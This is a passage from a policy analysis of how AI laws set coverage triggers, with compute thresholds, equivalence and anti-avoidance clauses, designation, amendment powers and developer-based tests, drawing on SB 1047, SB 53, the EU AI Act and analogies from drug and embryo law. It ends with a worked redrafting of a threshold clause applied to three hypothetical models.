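SB 1047 moved in the opposite direction in June 2024. It had covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models likely to perform as well as those. The amendment kept the compute figure, dropped the performance alternative and added a condition that the compute must cost more than $100 million. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this "The Big Flip" because the law would now grow weaker over time instead of stronger.

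Mowshowitz cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations then cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the effective threshold was already about 40 per cent above the 10^26 written in the bill. If the price halved, the threshold would rise to about 2.9 × 10^26. The bill also raised the dollar figure each year with inflation. Mowshowitz accepted that this might matter little in practice, since the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million, and that nobody could now claim that the bill threatened small firms.

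Adding an alternative trigger also adds that trigger's mistakes, because the law then covers everything that either trigger covers, and the drafter has to find the right number for each. A later version of SB 1047 covered existing models fine-tuned with 3 × 10^25 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that figure in its analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). According to leaked specifications, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that its models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about 65 million times less text. A change in behaviour is not necessarily dangerous, but nobody knew where between those two quantities the threshold belonged.

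### Equivalence clauses

The alternative that California dropped was an unusually ambitious attempt to keep a compute threshold current as methods improve. It covered a model whose training compute was "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with 10^26 operations "in 2024". The comparison was to be based on common benchmarks.

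The words "in 2024" fixed the performance standard. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the performance that took 10^26 operations in 2024 takes about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026 and 1.2 × 10^24 in 2028, so the compute threshold would have fallen without new legislation. If the clause had omitted those words, each model would have been compared with a 10^26-operation model from the same year, which would have benefited from the same progress. The clause would then have covered only models that were unusually efficient for their time.

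The bill's author may not have wanted the fixed version. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) mentions in a footnote that "in 2024" had stayed in the text by mistake and that he had agreed to remove it. The words were still there two months later, when he removed the whole clause.

According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics feared that the clause would eventually cover smaller models. It would have done so by design, but the bill exempted any model no more capable than one that plainly lacked dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz thought this exemption dealt with false alarms very well, though a small developer might have objected to certifying under penalty of perjury that its model qualified. The Assembly committee soon proposed removing the exemption as well.

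The clause had two faults. First, Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the end of 2024, so officials would have had to compare real models with a hypothetical one. Second, the clause depended on the performance that could be expected from a given amount of compute. The developer of a distilled model could argue that its compute was modest and that the model's ability came from the teacher. A safer clause would refer to the model's own expected performance and measure it against named, existing models.

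### Similarity and anti-avoidance clauses

Drug law has used similarity as a trigger for forty years. In the 1980s, chemists could make a new legal drug by changing one part of a banned molecule. To address this, the US Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 treats certain substances meant for human consumption as if they were banned drugs. Its definition of these substances refers to a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug, to a similar effect, and to a claim or intention that the substance will have such an effect.

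Congress joined these three items with "or", but most federal courts require a similar structure plus one of the other two, partly because a test of effect alone might cover alcohol or caffeine. Courts can therefore read a drafter's "or" as "and" if the plain reading covers too much.

Chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado found the Act too vague to apply to a drug called alphaethyltryptamine, because experts disagreed about whether its structure was substantially similar to that of a controlled drug, and a seller could not have known in advance. Appeal courts have mostly rejected such challenges. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reduced the problem of notice by requiring prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the law controlled the substance, or knew the features that made it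 an analogue. Each jury still decides similarity afresh. The authorities wanted more certainty for fentanyl, so in 2018 they temporarily banned a whole family of related substances, defined by listed changes to the molecule. Congress made that ban permanent in 2025.

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 covers any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect", regardless of its chemical similarity to banned drugs, apart from exempt products such as alcohol, caffeine, nicotine and medicines. A Home Office review in 2018 found that shops had largely stopped selling the new drugs openly, although street dealers had taken over some of the trade. Two trials about nitrous oxide collapsed in 2017 because the gas is also a medicine. The Court of Appeal later held that canisters sold for recreation were not exempt, but the government still banned nitrous oxide by name in 2023.

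Structural similarity would be a poor test for AI models, since a student model need not share any parameters with its teacher. Similarity of effect is closer to what lawmakers care about, but establishing it requires testing. Under a rule like the one in *McFadden*, liability would depend on whether the developer knew the results, so a developer could avoid it by not testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that any trigger based on dangerous properties discourages companies from investigating and disclosing them. A clause based on similarity of effect would therefore need an accompanying duty to test.

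Whether an anti-avoidance clause applies depends on the purpose of an arrangement. The UK's general anti-abuse rule for tax, in force since 2013, covers arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Its advisory panel published its first opinion in 2017, against a scheme that rewarded employees in gold bullion, much like the fine-wine bonuses, and bullion did not have to be added to a list first.

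SB 1047 had a narrower clause that required courts to disregard corporate formalities if a developer had arranged its affiliates "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability". This would have dealt with a shell company set up to hold a risky model, but it only affected who was liable and did not change which models the bill covered.

A wider clause could disregard any step taken mainly to keep a model below the threshold. The EU's doctrine of abuse might already do this. Such a clause would rarely apply to distillation, which usually has a real commercial purpose, and it would not address drift.

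### Designating a model by decision

Article 51(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission place a model in the systemic-risk class although it has not crossed 10^25 FLOP. The model must have "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of models with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data
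- the compute used in training, or signs of it such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- test results, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

This closes more gaps than any counting rule because it applies whether the ability came from distillation, reasoning training or a method not yet invented. It is also fairer than a broad interpretation by a court, because the provider learns of its new status from a published decision and can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

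The Commission must first notice the model, which is difficult. The Act partly addresses this by letting a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission. Designation also takes time and evidence, and the provider can contest it in court.

The Commission does not seem to have publicly designated any model below the compute line. With dozens of models above the line, officials may have had little reason to search below it. The Commission has used a similar power under the Digital Markets Act, which identifies dominant platforms mainly by their numbers of users. In April 2024 it designated Apple's iPadOS, which had not met those numbers. The investigation took almost eight months, which may be longer than an AI model stays near the frontier.

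### Powers to amend and duties to review

Designation deals with one model at a time, whereas a power to amend the threshold changes it for everyone. The main questions are who may use that power, whether they may raise the threshold, lower it, or do both, and whether anyone must consider using it.

| Law | Who can change the trigger | What they can change | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | The Commission | The compute figure, benchmarks and indicators | Parliament or the Council of the EU can object |
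| SB 1047, after the Assembly committee's amendments | A state agency, every year from 2027 | The two compute figures | Not the $100 million condition |
| SB 53 | The California Legislature, after yearly recommendations | The definitions of covered models and developers | The recommendations bind nobody |
| UK 1990 Act, as amended in 2008 | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | What counts as an embryo, egg, sperm or gamete | They can add things but not remove them |

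The Assembly committee gave two reasons for such a power. First, better data and methods might one day make a 10^25 model dangerous, so a threshold of 10^26 would be too high. Second, 10^26 models might prove harmless while models a thousand times larger existed, and testing every model above the threshold would overwhelm the regulator. The agency would have had to follow technical developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards, which would have limited its discretion.

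The power to amend SB 1047's thresholds could not have repaired the weakness that Mowshowitz had identified. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that a later version still let an agency update the compute thresholds but not the dollar threshold. The committee had admitted that if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million, and such models proved dangerous, only the Legislature could act. Legislators had reasons to keep control of the dollar figure, which protected small firms, but an agency cannot close a loophole created by a condition it has no power to change.

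SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend each year from 2027 whether to change the law's definitions, but leaves the decision to the legislature. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold itself, though it had not done so by July 2026. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring the regulator to publish either a new threshold every year or its reasons for keeping the old one.

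An automatic formula would remove the need for a decision. For example, a law could cover the 15 largest training runs of the past year, in line with the aim Erben and colleagues proposed. But nobody could apply this formula in advance, because developers do not know how much compute their competitors have used.

The British power addresses a problem left by the cloning case. *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008) describes powers to amend the definitions of "embryo", "gametes" and "human admixed embryo", and a further power to make consequential changes to other Acts, so a minister who adds a new entity can adjust other laws at the same time. Ministers do not seem to have used the power to widen the definition of an embryo, even for embryo models. It would be awkward to use for models because it can only bring them under the rules for embryos, not create lighter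 rules for them.

Delegated law can repeat the original mistake, as it did under another power in the same Act. In 2015 ministers used that power to permit mitochondrial donation, through regulations that describe two techniques step by step. Maternal spindle transfer moves the mother's chromosomes into a donor's egg before fertilisation, while pronuclear transfer moves the two pronuclei after fertilisation. A third technique uses the polar body, a small cell with its own set of chromosomes that an egg discards as it matures. Researchers had tried this in mice by 2014, but the 2015 regulations do not allow it, so permitting it would require new regulations. BioEdge's *Fertility watchdog wants to overhaul UK laws on embryos* reports that the HFEA wants to loosen the rules.

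Naming techniques is easier to defend in a permission than in a ban, because a permission that is too narrow makes families wait for a treatment, while a ban that is too narrow allows what it was meant to stop. Experts had reviewed those two techniques and could not have reviewed later ones. Still, ministers could have let the HFEA approve further techniques that met a stated safety test.

In *Regulate to Innovate*, Devaney (2026) credits amendments in primary and secondary legislation with helping the 1990 Act last nearly four decades. That is a good record, although Parliament took 18 years to rewrite the definition of an embryo.

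### Putting the trigger on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose defining the law's coverage by company rather than by model. Their sample clause applies to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also offer variants that count only spending on compute, that accept either measure, or that require both. Ball later joined the White House science office, but the proposal is not government policy.

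The money counts whether the company spends it on pre-training, distillation or reasoning practice. Officials would not have to decide whether to count compute twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, or what to do if a covered model discovers a better architecture and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold. The approach also covers risks that are not tied to a single model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm, sabotage by an employee, or hundreds of small models working together.

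It could also simplify the duties. A law that requires a report on each new model has to define when an altered model counts as new. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new ability in anything it trains, stores or runs.

SB 53 does this in part. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law has separate definitions for frontier models, the developers that train or begin to train them, and large frontier developers. A developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The heaviest duties therefore depend on both compute and revenue. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet would escape those duties whatever it trained. A test based on research spending would cover such a laboratory.

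The obvious way around such a trigger is to split the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other fields of law already deal with this, for example through common-control tests in banking, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham split would be easy to notice. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) counts as an affiliate anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, even through intermediaries. This is much better than the British subsidiary test of 1985, though it could still be unclear who controls a 50–50 venture. The definition also excludes a genuinely independent spin-off, so if twenty researchers leave with what they know and raise $300 million, their new company falls below both thresholds.

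A more basic objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer, although they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own. The proposal suits a legislature that wants to learn what is happening at the frontier, but not one that wants to regulate a particular ability wherever it appears.

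Their sample wording is also open to legal dispute. It covers research meant to produce reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company with large cloud and advertising businesses would have to decide which of its expenses count as spending on such research.

A mixed version avoids some of this by covering all the risky activities of any company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. The law would cover a small student model as well as its teacher if the same company had trained both, but it still wouldn't cover a student trained by someone else.

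### A lower line with limits on research

All the devices so far are meant to keep a trigger working as methods improve. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers slowing the improvement itself. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt the most advanced AI development, and he builds on a draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues published in 2025. States would ban training above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new ones. They would also restrict research that undermines the ban, such as work that raises general capabilities or makes it easier to spread training over many sites.

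The restriction on research exists because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the higher rate, a dangerous ability needs a tenth of the compute after about seven months. A government could keep lowering the threshold, but it would eventually have to monitor very small groups of chips. Barnett thinks regulation through compute would probably be infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. He favours stopping the training of such models because containing them afterwards is much harder, as a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

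Barnett acknowledges that the restriction would be difficult to enforce. Officials might track researchers and interview them regularly about their work, but researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate. States would also have to show one another that they had no secret programmes, and they may be as unwilling to allow inspections of classified research as of military data centres. Enforcement is easier now because few people can advance the frontier, but that advantage would largely disappear if AI systems did the research themselves.

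The agreement would also need to define research that increases general-purpose capabilities, and that definition would be another technical trigger. Research that makes training cheaper may also reduce energy use or improve a medical model. In the United States, a ban on publishing mathematical results would face a serious First Amendment challenge. No government has adopted such a regime. Barnett notes that his measures are less useful to governments willing to accept much lower assurance, and a drafter whose law only requires reports and tests can omit this device.

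### The devices side by side

| Device | Gap it closes | Main cost | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional definition | Another method gives the same result | Someone must prove the result | UK embryo law since 2009; Australia's covered iBlastoids |
| Triggers joined by "or" | Staying below one condition | Combines the false alarms of each | The 14-day limit; California replaced "or" with "and" |
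| Equivalence clause | Drift and more efficient methods | Needs a yardstick and a prediction | Dropped from SB 1047 in June 2024 |
| Similarity or anti-avoidance clause | Small changes and sham arrangements | Vague; purpose is hard to prove | Drug laws of 1986 and 2016; UK tax rule of 2013 |
| Designation | Any model that the number misses | Slow, and officials must notice the model | iPadOS in 2024; apparently no AI model below the line |
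| Amendment power or review duty | Drift in either direction | The regulator may not act | EU compute figure unchanged in July 2026 |
| Trigger on the developer | All techniques that save training compute | Misses small firms and spin-offs | SB 53, combined with a compute line |
| Lower line with research limits | Drift at its source | Intrusive and hard to verify | Proposed only |

### Redrafting a weak clause

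Suppose that a bill on testing and reporting contains this clause:

*A covered model is one whose pre-training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.*

The bill is meant to cover any AI model that matches the general ability of the best models on the day the bill becomes law. Three hypothetical models show how well a draft does this.

- Student matches the target. Its developer trained it with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on private text that a teacher model wrote using another 10^24. The same company trained the teacher with 2 × 10^25 and keeps it inside the company. It spends $2 billion a year on AI research.
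- Reasoner also matches the target. A start-up with a research budget of $80 million pre-trained it with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and used another 1.5 × 10^24 for reasoning training.
- Plodder does not come close. A company that spends $300 million a year pre-trained it inefficiently with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The clause misses Student and Reasoner and covers Plodder, so it is wrong about all three.

Version 1 changes what counts:

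*A covered model is one for which the developer and its affiliates used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in training, by any method. This includes generating training data and training any other model from whose outputs the covered model learned.*

Student's total is now 2.5 × 10^25, so the law covers it. Reasoner's is only 7.5 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues recommend a similar starting point, which counts all computation that directly contributes to a model's parameters unless a specific exclusion applies. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting teacher models and warns that developers could exploit rules that leave out repeated computation and discarded branches of training.

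Pistillo and Villalobos would instead correct for the savings by counting a model that reuses another as if it had taken up to ten times as much compute. At the full factor of ten, Student's own training and the text written for it, which come to 5 × 10^24, would count as 5 × 10^25. The correction works even if an unrelated developer owns the teacher, but it lowers the threshold to 10^24 for every distilled model, regardless of capability. Applying the same correction to heavy inference, which saves about a hundredfold, would lower the threshold to 10^23, the point at which the EU begins to treat a model as general-purpose.

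Version 2 adds an equivalence clause:

*… or one that performs at least as well as the reference models on the tests that the regulator has published, with the tools and settings that users will have.*

The reference models are the best ones on the day the bill becomes law, so the standard stays fixed. The law now covers Reasoner. It still covers Plodder, and it does not specify who has to run the tests.

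Version 3 deals with both:

*The developer of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations must run the tests. A model above 10^25 is not covered if it performs worse than the reference models on every test.*

Reasoner's developer must now test it, and Plodder's developer can leave the law's coverage. The law treats all three models correctly. But because low scores help a developer leave, the regulator needs the power to repeat the tests with its own staff.

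Version 4 provides for later methods:

*The regulator may designate a model that these rules miss. Each year it must publish new figures and tests, or its reasons for keeping the old ones. A change applies only to conduct after its publication.*

Nothing changes for the three models at first. But if efficiency improves threefold a year, a start-up could match Reasoner two years later with about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the testing threshold. Only a review or a designation would then subject the new model to testing.

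| Draft | Student | Reasoner | Plodder | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clause | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | 0 |
| Version 1: full count | Covered | Not covered | Covered | 1 |
| Version 2: equivalence | Covered | Covered | Covered | 2 |
| Version 3: testing line and way out | Covered | Covered | Not covered | 3 |
| Version 4: designation and review | Covered | Covered | Not covered | 3 |
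| A $1 billion spending trigger instead | Covered, through its developer | Not covered | Not covered | 2 |

The spending trigger is far shorter than the longest draft and does almost as well. It fails only on Reasoner, so a legislature has to decide how much to worry about capable models from small companies.

The better drafts also give developers less certainty. Under the original clause, a developer could check whether a model was covered with one calculation before training began. Under version 3, Reasoner's developer knows in advance that it will have to test the model, but can't find out whether the model is covered until it exists. That is tolerable if being covered means more tests and a report. If it meant a ban or a prison sentence, the developer could commit the offence before anyone could tell.
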